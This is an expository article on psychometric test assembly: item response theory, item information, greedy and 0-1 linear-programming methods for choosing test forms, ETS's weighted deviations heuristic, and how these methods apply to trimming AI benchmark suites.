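# Greedy and linear-programming test assembly, and its use in selecting AI evaluation suites

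## Items, ability and test information

Test assembly means choosing the questions for a test from a large collection. Psychometricians, who build and study tests, call each scored question an item, the collection an item pool and the chosen set a form. The form must satisfy rules about topics, length and items that cannot appear together, and its makers also want to know in advance how precisely it will measure. Testing agencies have treated this as a mathematical problem since the 1980s. People who evaluate AI systems now face a closely related problem when they cut a benchmark down to a practical size.

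Assembling a test is difficult partly because there are so many possible forms. *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming* (Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden, 1991) puts a typical pool at 300 to 500 items. A pool of 400 contains about 2 × 10⁵⁵ different forms of 40 items, far too many for a computer to list. Test makers therefore need a way to predict a form's precision from its items before anyone sits the test, and a way to search the pool that skips nearly all the possible forms.

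The older item statistics were a poor basis for such predictions because the share of people who answer an item correctly depends on who takes the test. As late as 2005, van der Linden complained in *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design* that the industry used its theory mainly to remove bad items after the fact, rather than to build tests to a specification.

### Response models

Item response theory separates the person from the item. It places both on one numerical scale, the person at an ability θ and the item at a difficulty b, and gives the probability P of a correct answer as a function of the two. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, only the difference matters:

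P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the probability climbs near b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter model also allows for guessing, with a floor c below which the probability never falls:

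P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, treat the last formula as the general case. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a to 1 gives Rasch's. Many texts multiply a by a constant D. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, took D = 1.7, which brings the logistic curve within 0.01 of an older model based on the normal distribution. The formulas above use D = 1, so anyone who copies a discrimination value from a published table has to check which D the table uses.

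Rasch's model assumes that all items discriminate equally. Birnbaum examined five multiple-choice tests taken by 3,805 people. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, the correlation between item score and test score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, a spread much too wide to be explained by sampling error. Equal discrimination is therefore a simplification for tests of this kind, but it is still useful because a model with one parameter per item needs less data.

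### What an item contributes

Birnbaum defined the information in a score as the squared slope of the expected score, as ability changes, divided by the variance of the score. A score is informative where a small change in ability shifts it a good deal compared with its chance scatter. For a single item the expected score is P and the variance is P(1 − P). In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so the ratio simplifies to

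I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, item information is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half. An item that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails contributes almost none. Peak information is proportional to the square of the discrimination, a. Hambleton and Jones print an illustrative bank of twelve items in which a runs from 0.36 to 1.85. Leaving guessing aside, the best item's peak is 26 times as high as the worst one's, though a more discriminating item is useful over a narrower range of ability. Guessing also reduces information. An item with a = 1 and a guessing floor of 0.25, as with four equally plausible options, gives 0.15 at θ = b, where a Rasch item would give 0.25.

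The information in a test form is the sum of the information in its items, assuming local independence. This means that among people of the same ability θ, a right answer to one item makes a right answer to another neither more nor less likely. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per item. Statisticians estimate ability by finding the θ that maximizes this logarithm. Information is the variance of the logarithm's slope with respect to θ. Because the items' terms are independent, the variances of their slopes add.

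The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1/√I, where I is the test information. If a form has forty Rasch items whose difficulty equals the test taker's ability, each item contributes 0.25 to the information, for a total of 10 and a standard error of about 0.32. The precision of the same form varies with ability. For a person one unit away from that difficulty, the information is 7.9 and the standard error is 0.36, and for a person three units away, they are 1.8 and 0.74. Halving the standard error where the form is most precise would take four times the information, or 160 such items.

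This arithmetic fails if the items depend on one another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, lists shared reading passages and shared prompt templates as common causes. The answers to five questions on one passage may be all right or all wrong, because a reader who misunderstands the passage misses all five. Summing their information counts them as five separate pieces of evidence and overstates the precision.

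### The target, and filling it by hand

A test maker can also use the standard error formula to find how much information a test needs. For an error of 0.32 at some ability level, the test needs information of about 10 there. The target is a list of such information values at chosen ability levels, or a smooth curve through them. Its shape depends on the purpose of the test. A scholarship examination needs its information at high ability levels, while a test that identifies pupils who need extra help needs it at low ones.

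Birnbaum proposed using the target as a template for choosing items, and Lord (1977), in *Practical Applications of Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, turned this idea into a working procedure. Hambleton and Jones describe it in four steps. The test maker draws the target curve, picks items whose information falls in the parts that are hardest to fill, recalculates the total after each addition, and continues until the total is close enough to the target. The test maker also considers content rules while choosing items. Their example is easier than a real case because its target is the information curve of all twelve items in their bank, so selecting all twelve matches the target exactly.

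This is a kind of greedy selection, which builds the test one item at a time, adds the item that looks best at each step, and never revisits a choice. It is quick and easy to explain, but it rarely gives the shortest test. A pool of three items, all with a = 2, is enough to show why.

| Item | Difficulty b | Information at θ = −0.5 | Information at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
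| Middle | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Suppose the target information is 1.4 at both ability levels. A greedy test maker takes the middle item first because it closes the most of the gap, 1.57 summed over the two levels, compared with 1.42 for either of the others. Adding the easy item next leaves the upper level short at 1.21, and adding the hard item instead leaves the lower level short by the same amount, so the greedy form ends up with all three items. The easy and hard items alone reach 1.42 at both levels, so the shortest form contains only those two and leaves out the middle item, even though it is the best single item.

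With hundreds of items, nobody can spot this by eye. Content rules make it worse, since a test maker who uses up the good geometry items early may have to fill the last algebra places with whatever remains. When the curve reaches the target, the procedure doesn't show whether a shorter form was possible. Better greedy rules help somewhat. *Item selection using an average growth approximation of target information functions* (1992) describes several that consider the whole ability range at once and track a moving average of the remaining distance to the target, but they don't prove that the form is the best either.

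### Linear programmes and whole items

A linear programme is the problem of finding values for unknown quantities that make one weighted sum of them as large or as small as possible, while keeping other weighted sums of them within stated limits. Industry has long used linear programmes to plan production, and standard methods solve very large ones quickly.

Test assembly can be written as a linear programme because item information adds up. Each item has an unknown x, equal to 1 if the form includes the item and 0 if it does not. The form's information at a given ability is then a weighted sum of the x's, with the item information as weights. The testing time is also a weighted sum, with minutes as weights, and so is the number of algebra items. A rule that two items must not appear together becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. A linear programme in which every unknown has to be 0 or 1 is called a 0-1 programme.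 According to Adema and colleagues, Theunissen wrote the first one for tests in 1985.

The problem is hard because each item must be either included whole or left out. Dropping that requirement and letting each x take any value between 0 and 1 gives the relaxation of the problem, which is an ordinary linear programme. For the three items above, the relaxed solution takes all of the middle item and 0.43 of each of the other two, for a total of 1.86 items. This total is a lower bound on the length of a real form, because every form of whole items that meets the target also satisfies the relaxed problem. Any such form therefore needs at least two items.

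Branch and bound uses such limits to avoid checking every combination of items. It picks an item that the relaxation included only in part, say the easy one, and splits the problem into forms with that item and forms without it. Without the easy item, the other two reach only 1.21 at θ = −0.5, which is below the target, so the search drops that half. With the easy item, the new relaxed answer is 1.98 items: the easy one and 0.98 of the hard one. The search then splits on the hard item, includes it, and finds a form of two whole items that meets the target. The search can stop there because the lower limit was already two, which proves that no shorter form exists.

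With several hundred items in the pool, the tree of splits can still grow too large for any computer to search, and its size depends a good deal on the constraints. Adema and colleagues therefore stopped at the first form of whole items within half a per cent of the relaxed optimum. They argued that this was acceptable because the item parameters are only estimates. The resulting form may not be optimal, but there is a known limit on how far it falls short, which plain greedy selection does not provide.

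### Models as test takers

These terms apply to AI evaluation with little change. The test takers are models, and the items are benchmark questions or agent tasks. The scores form a matrix with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* points out that for agent tasks, the test taker is a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it call tools and recover from errors. An ability estimated from agent-task scores therefore partly reflects the scaffold.

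Calibration, the estimation of item parameters from past answers, differs between human testing and AI evaluation. Hambleton and Jones generally ask for more than 500 test takers, who need not be representative of the people who will sit the test but must vary widely in ability. An early calibration by Lord, which Birnbaum reports, used 3,000 people and 90 items. AI evaluation data instead has thousands of items and few models. The data for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, contains more than twice as many answers as Lord's, but they come from only 48 models.

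Ability and difficulty enter Rasch's formula symmetrically, so the calculation for forty items also works for the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty. In the best case, where every test taker's ability is known and equals the item's difficulty, N test takers give a standard error of 2/√N. Standard errors in real calibrations are larger.

| Calibration data | Test takers | Items | Best-case standard error of a difficulty |
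|---|---|---|---|
| Lord's early calibration | 3,000 people | 90 | 0.04 |
| Minimum in Hambleton and Jones | 500 people | any | 0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 134 models with scaffolds | 500 | 0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48 models | 12,257 | 0.29 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 14 models with scaffolds | 812 | 0.53 |

Discriminations are harder to estimate than difficulties, and an assembly programme that treats the estimates as exact will favour items whose discriminations are overestimated.

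Evaluators have an advantage over examiners because a model can answer the same item many times from a fresh start, whereas a person's memory of the item spoils a second attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this lets evaluators estimate the response probability directly. Repetition makes the estimate for each model and item more precise, but it does not add models. If 48 models happen to have odd strengths on a particular question, asking them again will not average those out.

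The analyst has to fix the zero of the ability scale, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* recommends centring, which puts the average model at zero, but that average moves each time stronger models join the sample unless some items or models stay fixed as anchors. The same chapter leaves open whether difficulties calibrated on 2023 models can be used for 2024 models. Even if they can, the items may be too easy to give much information about the newer models. A Rasch item whose difficulty is four units below a model's ability gives information of 0.018, so a form would need about fourteen such items to match one whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

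## A 40-question language test assembled by linear programming

In 1991 Adema and colleagues solved an assembly problem of realistic size, using a computer to choose 40 English items from a simulated pool of 600 under rules on topic, format and testing time. They wrote every requirement as a linear equation or inequality, so the example shows the whole method. The first step was to decide what the programme should optimise.

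### The shortest form or the most informative one

Theunissen (1985), in *Binary Programming and Test Design*, minimised the number of items. The test maker picks a few ability levels θₖ and states the information T(θₖ) wanted at each. With a 0-1 unknown xᵢ for each item, the model is

minimise Σ xᵢ

subject to Σ Iᵢ(θₖ) xᵢ ≥ T(θₖ) at every chosen level θₖ

Three or four levels are usually enough because information curves are smooth, so a form that reaches the target at two neighbouring levels generally stays above it between them.

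A year later, Theunissen's *Some Applications of Optimization Algorithms in Test Design and Adaptive Testing* compared the task to packing a knapsack as lightly as possible with contents of at least a given value. Each item weighs 1, and its value is its information. With a single ability level and no other rules, the test maker can find the shortest form without a programme by ranking the items by their information at that level and taking them from the top. With two or more levels, the rankings conflict and the problem becomes a 0-1 programme. For pools of 300 or 500 Rasch items and up to five levels, an exact solution took between 41 and 130 seconds on a DEC-10 mainframe.

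The same paper describes a greedy rule by Theunissen's colleague Verstralen. At each step, the rule finds the ability level furthest below its target, adds the unused item with the most information at that level, and recalculates the shortfall at every level. It reached the optimum in all five trial problems, in 6 to 14 seconds on a small personal computer. It also solves the three-item example from the previous section, where a simpler greedy rule failed. It takes the easy item for the lower level, then the hard item for the upper one, and stops with two items. But there were only five trial problems, none had content rules, and Theunissen did not know whether the rule would always do so well.

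The minimum-length model has two practical drawbacks. The test maker has to name absolute information values, which few teachers or examiners have a feel for, and cannot fix the length of the test, although the timetable often does. Van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga avoided both in a model that they published in 1989. The test maker fixes the number of items n and describes only the shape of the target, with a number rₖ for each ability level:

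maximise z

subject to Σ Iᵢ(θₖ) xᵢ ≥ rₖz at every chosen level θₖ

and Σ xᵢ = n

This is a maximin model, because it maximizes the lowest information relative to the wanted shape. To find that shape, an interviewer can draw the ability scale as a line and ask the test maker to spread 100 chips along it according to how precise the test should be at each level. The number of chips at a level is its r. If the test maker puts 20 chips at θ = −1, 30 at 0 and 50 at 1, a form with z = 0.1 has information of at least 2, 3 and 5 at these levels. A larger z raises all three minimums in the same proportion. Only the relative numbers of chips matter, since doubling them all would halve z and leave the chosen items the same.

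### The specification as constraints

The simulated pool has 200 items each for vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension. In each group, the first 100 items are multiple-choice and the rest are essay questions. All items fit the Rasch model. Adema and colleagues drew the difficulties from a standard normal distribution and the time each item takes uniformly from 20 to 60 seconds. Their hypothetical test maker wants about equal information at θ = −1, 0 and 1, so every r is 1.

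| Specification | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Information of at least z at θ = −1, 0 and 1 | Σ Iᵢ(θₖ) xᵢ − z ≥ 0, once for each level |
| 14 vocabulary items | x₁ + … + x₂₀₀ = 14 |
| 16 grammar items | x₂₀₁ + … + x₄₀₀ = 16 |
| 10 reading comprehension items | x₄₀₁ + … + x₆₀₀ = 10 |
| 16 multiple-choice items | sum of x over the 300 multiple-choice items = 16 |
| 24 essay items | sum of x over the 300 essay items = 24 |
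| At most 1,500 seconds | Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ 1,500, where tᵢ is the time for item i |
| At most one of the first ten items, which share a topic | x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 1 |

That makes ten constraints for 600 items. The length of 40 needs no separate constraint because the three topic quotas add up to it. The essay quota is also redundant, because a form of 40 items with 16 multiple-choice questions must have 24 essay questions. The time limit does affect the selection. Forty average items would take 1,600 seconds, so the selected items have to be quicker than average overall.

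The last constraint uses a single sum to allow at most one of ten mutually exclusive items. Test makers need the same kind of rule when one question gives away the answer to another. They could also write the constraint as 45 rules, one for each pair of items. The two versions are equivalent when items must be selected whole, but not in the relaxation, which can select fractions of items. Under the 45 rules, it could select half of each item, for a total of five, whereas the single sum limits the total to one. The single sum therefore keeps the relaxed problem closer to the real one and leaves less work for branch and bound.

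Other rules force items together. If a later question builds on the answers to earlier ones, the form must include the whole group or none of it. For a group of four, the constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 4x₁ enforces this. A conditional rule such as x₁ ≤ x₇ puts item 7 into every form that contains item 1. Theunissen also showed how to combine several such rules with Boolean algebra and find the combinations of items that satisfy them all. Each permitted combination can then enter the programme as a unit.

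### Solving it in 26.5 seconds

The relaxed problem has an optimum of z = 7.861, and most items in this solution are whole. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programmes, returns a solution with no more fractional unknowns than constraints, so here it can split at most ten of the 600 items.

Ordinary branch and bound has little basis for discarding branches until it finds a form made of whole items. Adema and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their half per cent tolerance from the start. They assumed that a form with 99.5% of the relaxed value existed, so the search could immediately drop every branch whose relaxed value fell below that threshold, 7.822.

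They also shrank the problem before the search began. The simplex method gives an optimum and a reduced cost for each item that it took completely or left out completely. If the form had to drop an item that was taken, or include one that was left out, z would fall by at least that item's reduced cost. Adema and colleagues fixed every item whose reduced cost was more than 0.01% of the relaxed optimum, or about 0.0008. The search then had to decide only about the remaining items, most of which were close substitutes for one another.

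The analyst has to guess both percentages. If they are too strict, the search ends quickly without finding a form, and the analyst has to relax them and rerun it. Strict settings can work for Rasch items because their information curves all have the same shape. The settings have to be looser for the three-parameter model, where the curves differ more, and for tests with many content rules.

The assembled form had z = 7.859. The relaxed optimum was 7.861, so the form is at most about 0.03% below the best possible one, well within the tolerance. On a DEC-2060 mainframe, the relaxation took 16.7 seconds and the search another 9.8. According to the paper, nobody at the time could generally solve a 0-1 problem of this size exactly in a realistic time.

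### Why the middle of the scale got more information

The finished form has information of 7.859 at θ = −1, 9.982 at θ = 0 and 7.859 at θ = 1. The test maker wanted about the same information at all three levels, but the model sets only lower bounds. Information above z at one of the levels does not change the objective.

Forty Rasch items of difficulty 0 would give information values of 7.86, 10 and 7.86. The published values are almost exactly the same, so nearly all the chosen items must have difficulties close to 0. A pool of 600 items with difficulties drawn from a standard normal distribution has about 95 within 0.2 of zero, enough to fill the quotas with almost no loss of information.

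Items of middle difficulty are the best choice for the two outer levels, θ = −1 and θ = 1, because those levels are close together compared with the width of a Rasch item's information curve. An item with difficulty 0 has information of 0.197 at both levels. An item with difficulty 1 has 0.25 at θ = 1 but only 0.105 at θ = −1, an average of 0.177. If the test maker had chosen levels of −2 and 2 instead, an item with difficulty −2 or 2 would average 0.134 and an item with difficulty 0 only 0.105, so the solver would have picked a wider range of difficulties.

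The extra information in the middle therefore doesn't reduce the information at the ends. Forcing the curve to be flat would have made the test worse. The best exactly flat form of forty Rasch items has half its difficulties near −1.4 and half near 1.4, and its information is about 6.3 at all three levels, which is lower than the published form's at every level. De Gruijter (1990), in *Test construction by means of linear programming*, also questioned the relevance of uniform targets for the minimum-length model, and showed that the items it selects depend on the pool's characteristics.

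A test maker who still needs a flat information curve can add upper bounds. *Automated Test Assembly in R* (Becker, Debeer and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage test in which a person's results on the first set of questions determine whether the second set is easy, medium or hard. The first set has to measure people of all abilities, so its designers required the information at three ability levels to stay within 0.5 of each other.

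### Two parallel forms

Testing agencies often need several versions of a test, because people who have taken it can share the questions with others. Two versions, or forms, are parallel if their information curves are identical. In their second example, Adema and colleagues assembled two parallel forms of 30 items from a pool of 300 Rasch items.

Each of the 300 items now has two unknowns, one for each form, and a constraint, xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ ≤ 1, that keeps it from appearing in both. Each form must have 30 items and information of at least z at θ = −1, 0 and 1. Since z is the same for both forms, the solver cannot raise it by giving one form all the most informative items.

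| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 5.898 | 7.436 | 5.862 |
| Form 2 | 5.876 | 7.424 | 5.877 |

The relaxed optimum was 5.882 and the value for whole items was 5.862, after 65.4 seconds of computing. The standard errors of the two forms agree to two decimal places at all three levels, so it makes no practical difference which form a person takes.

The alternative is to assemble the forms one after the other, which risks leaving only poor items for the last. This pool has so many good items that if the first form took the thirty closest to difficulty 0 and the second took the next thirty, the second would lose only about 0.3% of its information. The order matters much more in pools with fewer good items. Becker and colleagues warn that when designers assemble a two-stage test in sequence, the first stage can use up items that the second stage needs to meet its specifications.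 *Simultaneous assembly of multiple test forms* (1998) applied 0-1 programming to a former pool of the Law School Admission Test, the entrance examination for American law schools, once for a set of parallel forms and once for forms whose targets shifted systematically from one to the next.

A shared lower bound does not guarantee parallel forms either. It worked here because Rasch items all have the same peak information, so both forms came close to the maximum information thirty items can give. If some items discriminate much better than others, one form can lie well above z while the other barely reaches it, and this gap does not affect the objective. Luo (2020), in *Automated Test Assembly with Mixed‐Integer Programming*, addressed this problem with a maximin model that raises the lowest information and narrows the largest difference in a single objective, so the test maker does not have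 to choose a tolerance. In two simulation studies, the model made the forms considerably more parallel and kept their information fairly high.

### Specifications in general, and questions that share a passage

Van der Linden's 2005 textbook turned such examples into a general method. It divides the properties that a specification can mention into quantitative, categorical and logical ones. Quantitative properties, such as information and time, lead to weighted sums with limits. Categorical properties, such as topic and format, lead to counts. Logical properties are relations between items, such as mutual exclusion. The 40-item test contains all three. The book then applies the same approach to multiple forms, tests of several abilities and adaptive tests, and treats nonlinear objectives separately. It also uses linear programming to calculate how many items of each kind a testing agency's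 writers should produce.

Ronald Hambleton recalls in the book's foreword that some test developers at first feared losing control of their tests. It later became clear that they could treat the computer's form as a first draft for a committee to review and revise. This division of labour is sensible because a solver applies only the rules that somebody has written down.

Reading tests need an additional device because their questions come in sets that share a passage. The simplest solution is to treat a passage with all its questions as one large item. Theunissen suggested this in 1986, with a stored information curve for each text. A second way is to keep the questions separate and add constraints that force in the whole set as soon as the form includes one of them. The third and most flexible way gives each passage its own 0-1 unknown, y. If a form that uses the passage should have between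 four and six of its questions, the constraints are

4y ≤ sum of x over the passage's questions ≤ 6y

When y = 0, the form can include none of the passage's questions, and when y = 1, it must include four, five or six. The solver therefore chooses passages and questions together.

*Optimal assembly of tests with item sets* (van der Linden, 2000) compared six methods for such problems on two item banks from the Law School Admission Test. Forms that met all the constraints took little computing time to find, and the methods that chose passages and questions simultaneously came closest to the target information. But Becker and colleagues point out that testing agencies often keep sets fixed, because removing some of a passage's questions may change how the others function. Questions on the same passage remain statistically dependent under all these constraints, so the calculated information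 may still be too high.

### Solvers and software

Test makers can now solve these problems with general-purpose solvers instead of writing their own search procedures. Donoghue (2015), in *Comparison of Integer Programming (IP) Solvers for Automated Test Assembly (ATA)*, found that solvers ranged in price from free to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in interface from ordinary programming to Excel plug-ins. The free ones are adequate for many problems. Diao and van der Linden, in *Automated test assembly using lp_solve version 5.5 in R*, demonstrated one of them on three problems, including assembling several forms at once with absolute targets, and Luo compared four.

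Becker and colleagues think the main obstacles are that many practitioners have never heard of these methods and that others lack the time to turn a specification into equations and learn a solver's commands. Their R package, eatATA, has a function for each common kind of rule and passes the result to GLPK, lpSolve, SYMPHONY or the commercial solver Gurobi. In their smallest example, the user asks for the ten items out of 30 that give the most information at θ = 0 and take eight minutes in total, plus or minus five seconds. GLPK solves this almost instantly. They include the tolerance because requiring exactly eight minutes would exclude good forms for no practical reason.

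The printed values in this example also depend on the scaling constant D. An item of difficulty −0.49 has information of 0.61 at θ = 0, whereas the Rasch formula with D = 1 gives 0.24. The package's figures correspond to D = 1.7, which multiplies every item's peak information by 2.89. Applying an absolute target from a source that uses D = 1 to these values would produce a form that is far too short.

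A larger example assigns items from a pool of 209 to eight blocks, with rules on timing, difficulty, format, shared passages and the required reuse of items from earlier years. GLPK finds an acceptable solution very quickly but takes a long time to finish the search. Becker and colleagues recommend setting a time limit in such cases and consider the best solution found by then good enough for most purposes.

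Simpler problems now take very little computing time. Von Davier (2026), in *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems*, repeatedly assembled 40-item forms from a simulated pool of 1,000 items, and a 0-1 programme took about 28 milliseconds per form on a single processor. The objective was a plain weighted sum and most of the rules were quotas, which makes the problem easier than a maximin one. The forms had 2.8 times the information of forms drawn at random within the same quotas. But about 120 of the 1,000 items got practically all the use, even though the objective penalised items that had appeared often. This is a security problem for an examination, because future test takers are most likely to hear about the most informative questions.

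Some specifications are still hard to solve. Becker and colleagues left out direct limits on how many items two forms may share, because such limits greatly increase computing time. Whether an item appears in both forms depends on the product of two unknowns, so a linear programme needs an extra variable for each item in each pair of forms. For eight forms and 209 items, that is 5,852 extra variables. Questionnaires in which people choose between two statements are harder still, because the solver has to select pairs instead of single items. *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires* gives an example in which 60 statements about five traits form 1,440 possible pairs, and controlling precision across a coarse grid of trait levels takes 3,645 constraints. The test maker also has to solve the problem several times with different settings, which may take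 unrealistically long on current computers.

Researchers disagree about how often such difficulties justify a special-purpose heuristic, a fast search method that offers no proof of how good its answer is. An article in *Applied Psychological Measurement* compared heuristics with general solvers. *Comment on Three-Element Item Selection Procedures for Multiple Forms Assembly* replied that the article had formulated its test problems inefficiently, and presented solver solutions to 35 real problems with multiple forms. Formulation also matters for the ten mutually exclusive items in the 1991 example, where one sum and 45 pair rules describe the same forms but require different amounts of computation.

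## Greedy assembly of ETS tests compared with an exact solver

A faster solver does not help when no form that can be built from the item pool meets the whole specification. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL, often had this problem. *A Model and Heuristic For Solving Very Large Item Selection Problems* (Swanson and Stocking, 1993) reports that published studies had used pools of at most 1,000 items and usually fewer than 50 constraints, while real testing programmes had pools of 300 to 5,000 items and 50 to 300 constraints.

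Besides topics and formats, a specification could limit the number of items by any one writer, set how many items refer to women or minorities, and control how often each answer letter is correct. One geometry item could count towards several of these rules at once, so test makers could not fill each quota from a separate part of the pool. When rules overlap like this, a shortage of a few kinds of item can make it impossible to satisfy them all, and the 0-1 programme then has no solution.

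### Constraints as wishes

Swanson and Stocking, who both worked at ETS, noted that test specialists expect this. If they cannot meet every rule, they come as close as they can, and they revise the form afterwards anyway. The two researchers therefore treated the rules as desired properties and gave each one a weight. For rule j, let qⱼ be the form's total, which may be a number of items or the information at some ability level, and let Lⱼ and Uⱼ be its lower and upper bounds. The shortfall is Lⱼ − qⱼ if the total is too low, the excess is qⱼ − Uⱼ if it is too high, and both are otherwise zero. The weighted deviations model is then

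minimise Σ wⱼ (shortfallⱼ + excessⱼ)

subject to Σ xᵢ = n

If a rule asks for two to five geometry items, a form with four has no deviation, and a form with one or six has a deviation of 1. The model is still a mixed-integer programme that a solver can handle, with the deviations as continuous variables. Almost any set of n items is now allowed, and the solver looks for the one that deviates least from the rules.

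The model also puts an upper bound on information, unlike the maximin model of the 1991 language test. Swanson and Stocking included the bound because successive editions of a test should measure equally well, and because a programme that always maximises information uses up the best items, so later editions get worse.

The weights are hard to choose because information and item counts have different units. With equal weights, a shortfall of 1 in information is penalized as much as one missing geometry item, although it takes at least four Rasch items to supply that much information. Some rules also allow no exceptions, such as Swanson and Stocking's example of a reading test that must contain exactly one science passage. A large weight makes a second science passage very unlikely but cannot rule it out, as Huitzing, Veldkamp and Verschoor (2004) point out in *Infeasibility in Automated Test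 Assembly Models*. Such a rule has to remain a strict constraint.

### Selection with a look-ahead

ETS needed a method that ran on a personal computer, so Swanson and Stocking wrote a greedy one. It first fills the form:

1. For every unused item t, work out the total that the form would be expected to reach on each rule if t came next.
2. Compare these totals with the bounds and add up the weighted deviations.
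3. Add the item with the smallest sum to the form.
4. Repeat until the form has n items.

A replacement phase then tries to improve the result:

5. Provisionally add one more item, chosen in the same way but by actual instead of expected totals.
6. Find the item whose removal would now reduce the weighted deviations most.
7. If the swap lowers the sum, keep it and go back to step 5. Otherwise stop.

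The expected total in step 1 assumes that all later picks are random. For the kth pick it is

qⱼ = (total so far) + aₜⱼ + (n − k)vⱼ

where aₜⱼ is what item t contributes to rule j and vⱼ is the average contribution of an item in the pool. Without the last term, the method would happily take items of a common kind early on, because they help to fill lower bounds, and would run into the upper bounds later.

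Suppose a 40-item form needs 6 to 8 geometry items and 10 to 15 algebra items, and the pool is 10% geometry and 50% algebra. The table shows the first pick, with all weights equal to 1.

| First item | Expected geometry items | Expected algebra items | Deviations with look-ahead | Deviations without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 4.9 | 19.5 | 1.1 + 4.5 = 5.6 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Algebra | 3.9 | 20.5 | 2.1 + 5.5 = 7.6 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
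| Neither | 3.9 | 19.5 | 2.1 + 4.5 = 6.6 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

Geometry and algebra tie until the look-ahead is added, which ranks the scarce geometry item first and algebra last, because random picks would already supply too much algebra. The forecast is crude because later picks are not really random, but it is quick to compute. In the ETS data, the replacement phase usually could not improve the tests assembled this way.

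The method checks whether an item would bring a new passage into the form. It adds a penalty if a passage would end up with only one item, and another if some passages would have many more items than others. When items give away each other's answers, the program drops the rest from consideration once one is in the form.

### A textbook example with ten items

Parshall, Spray and colleagues (2002), in *Practical Considerations in Computer-Based Testing*, demonstrate the method on a pool small enough to check by hand. The test maker chooses five of ten items, two from content area A and three from B. The chosen items' proportions of correct answers must add up to between 3.00 and 3.50, so test takers average 60 to 70% correct. Their contributions to the standard deviation of the total score must add up to between 0.50 and 0.60. All weights are 1, and selection starts from item 2.

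The example also shows the problem of units. A form with three A items and two B items misses each quota by one item, for a total deviation of 2. A form that misses the last band by the band's whole width has a deviation of 0.1. A test maker who considers these failures equally serious would need to give the last rule a weight of 20.

*Automated Test Assembly* (Gurkan and Chajewski, 2020), the manual for the R package ata, reproduces the example with a function for the weighted deviations method. It also gives the same bounds to a second function, which uses the exact solver lpSolve and treats the bounds as strict constraints. The second function returns either a form that satisfies all four rules or no form. The greedy function always returns five items, and the user has to check which rules they break. There are only 252 ways to choose five items from ten, so a computer could also list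 them all.

### Luecht's moving target

Luecht and Hirsch's 1992 average-growth method looks ahead differently. At each step, it divides the information still missing by the number of items still to be chosen, and takes the item that comes closest to this average across the ability range. If a 40-item form needs information of 10 at some ability level, the target for the first item is 0.25. If the first 10 items supply only 2.2 in total, the target for each of the other 30 rises to 0.26.

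The two methods can select different items. Suppose the average item in the pool supplies 0.15 at that level, and the choice is between items that supply 0.25 and 0.50. The ETS method projects final totals of 6.10 and 6.35, both too low, so it selects the stronger item, which comes closer to the target. Luecht and Hirsch's method selects the weaker one because it exactly matches the average still needed per item. This saves strong items for other forms, which matters to an agency assembling several forms from one pool.

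In 1998, Luecht extended the idea to tests with content rules and called the method the normalized weighted absolute deviation heuristic. It rescales each item's distance from the moving target by the sum of the distances of all remaining items, and gives priority to items from content categories that are still short of items. According to Huitzing and colleagues, by 2004 test makers had used both this heuristic and the ETS model successfully for several years.

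### Eight tests solved both ways

Swanson and Stocking tried their method on specifications and items from active testing programmes. Many of the assemblies, perhaps most, had no deviations, which no solver can improve on, so the comparison covers eight tests for which some deviation remained. A general solver minimised the same weighted sum by branch and bound on the same personal computer, which had a 20 MHz processor and 4 MB of memory.

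| Test | Greedy form missed | Solver's form missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Section of a test, small pool | 1 rule by 1 item | the same rule by 1 |
| 2. Section of a test, pool with 38 item sets | 1 rule by 3 | the same rule by 3 |
| 3. Full-length verbal test | 1 rule by 3 | 1 rule by 2 |
| 4. Short version of a longer test | 8 rules by 1, 1 rule by 3 | 3 rules by 1 |
| 5. Section of a test, large pool | 4 rules by 1 | 1 rule by 1 |
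| 6. Large pool, most rules hard to meet | 1 rule by 3 | 1 rule by 3 |
| 7. Full-length test, information bounds at 11 levels | 3 rules by 1, and information at 3 levels | the same 3 rules by 1 |
| 8. Full-length test, large pool | 5 rules by 1, 1 rule by 2 | 3 rules by 1 |

The greedy method equalled the solver on three tests and did worse on five. It had the most trouble with the fourth test, where the rules were hard to meet all together, though no single rule was extraordinarily hard. One would expect a method that picks items one at a time to do badly on such a problem. In the first, second and sixth tests, by contrast, the pool had too few items of some kind, which no search method can fix.

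Some rules in the eighth test had weights above 1, so the weighted deviations were 11 for the greedy form and 7 for the solver's. The greedy form broke all three rules that the solver's form broke, and those rules accounted for at least 7 of the greedy form's 11 points.

The two methods mostly chose different items. Their forms typically shared a quarter to a third of their items, and the overlap ranged from none to about 60%. Large pools evidently contain many forms of similar quality that share few items, so an algorithm's choice of one item over another is weak evidence that the chosen item is better.

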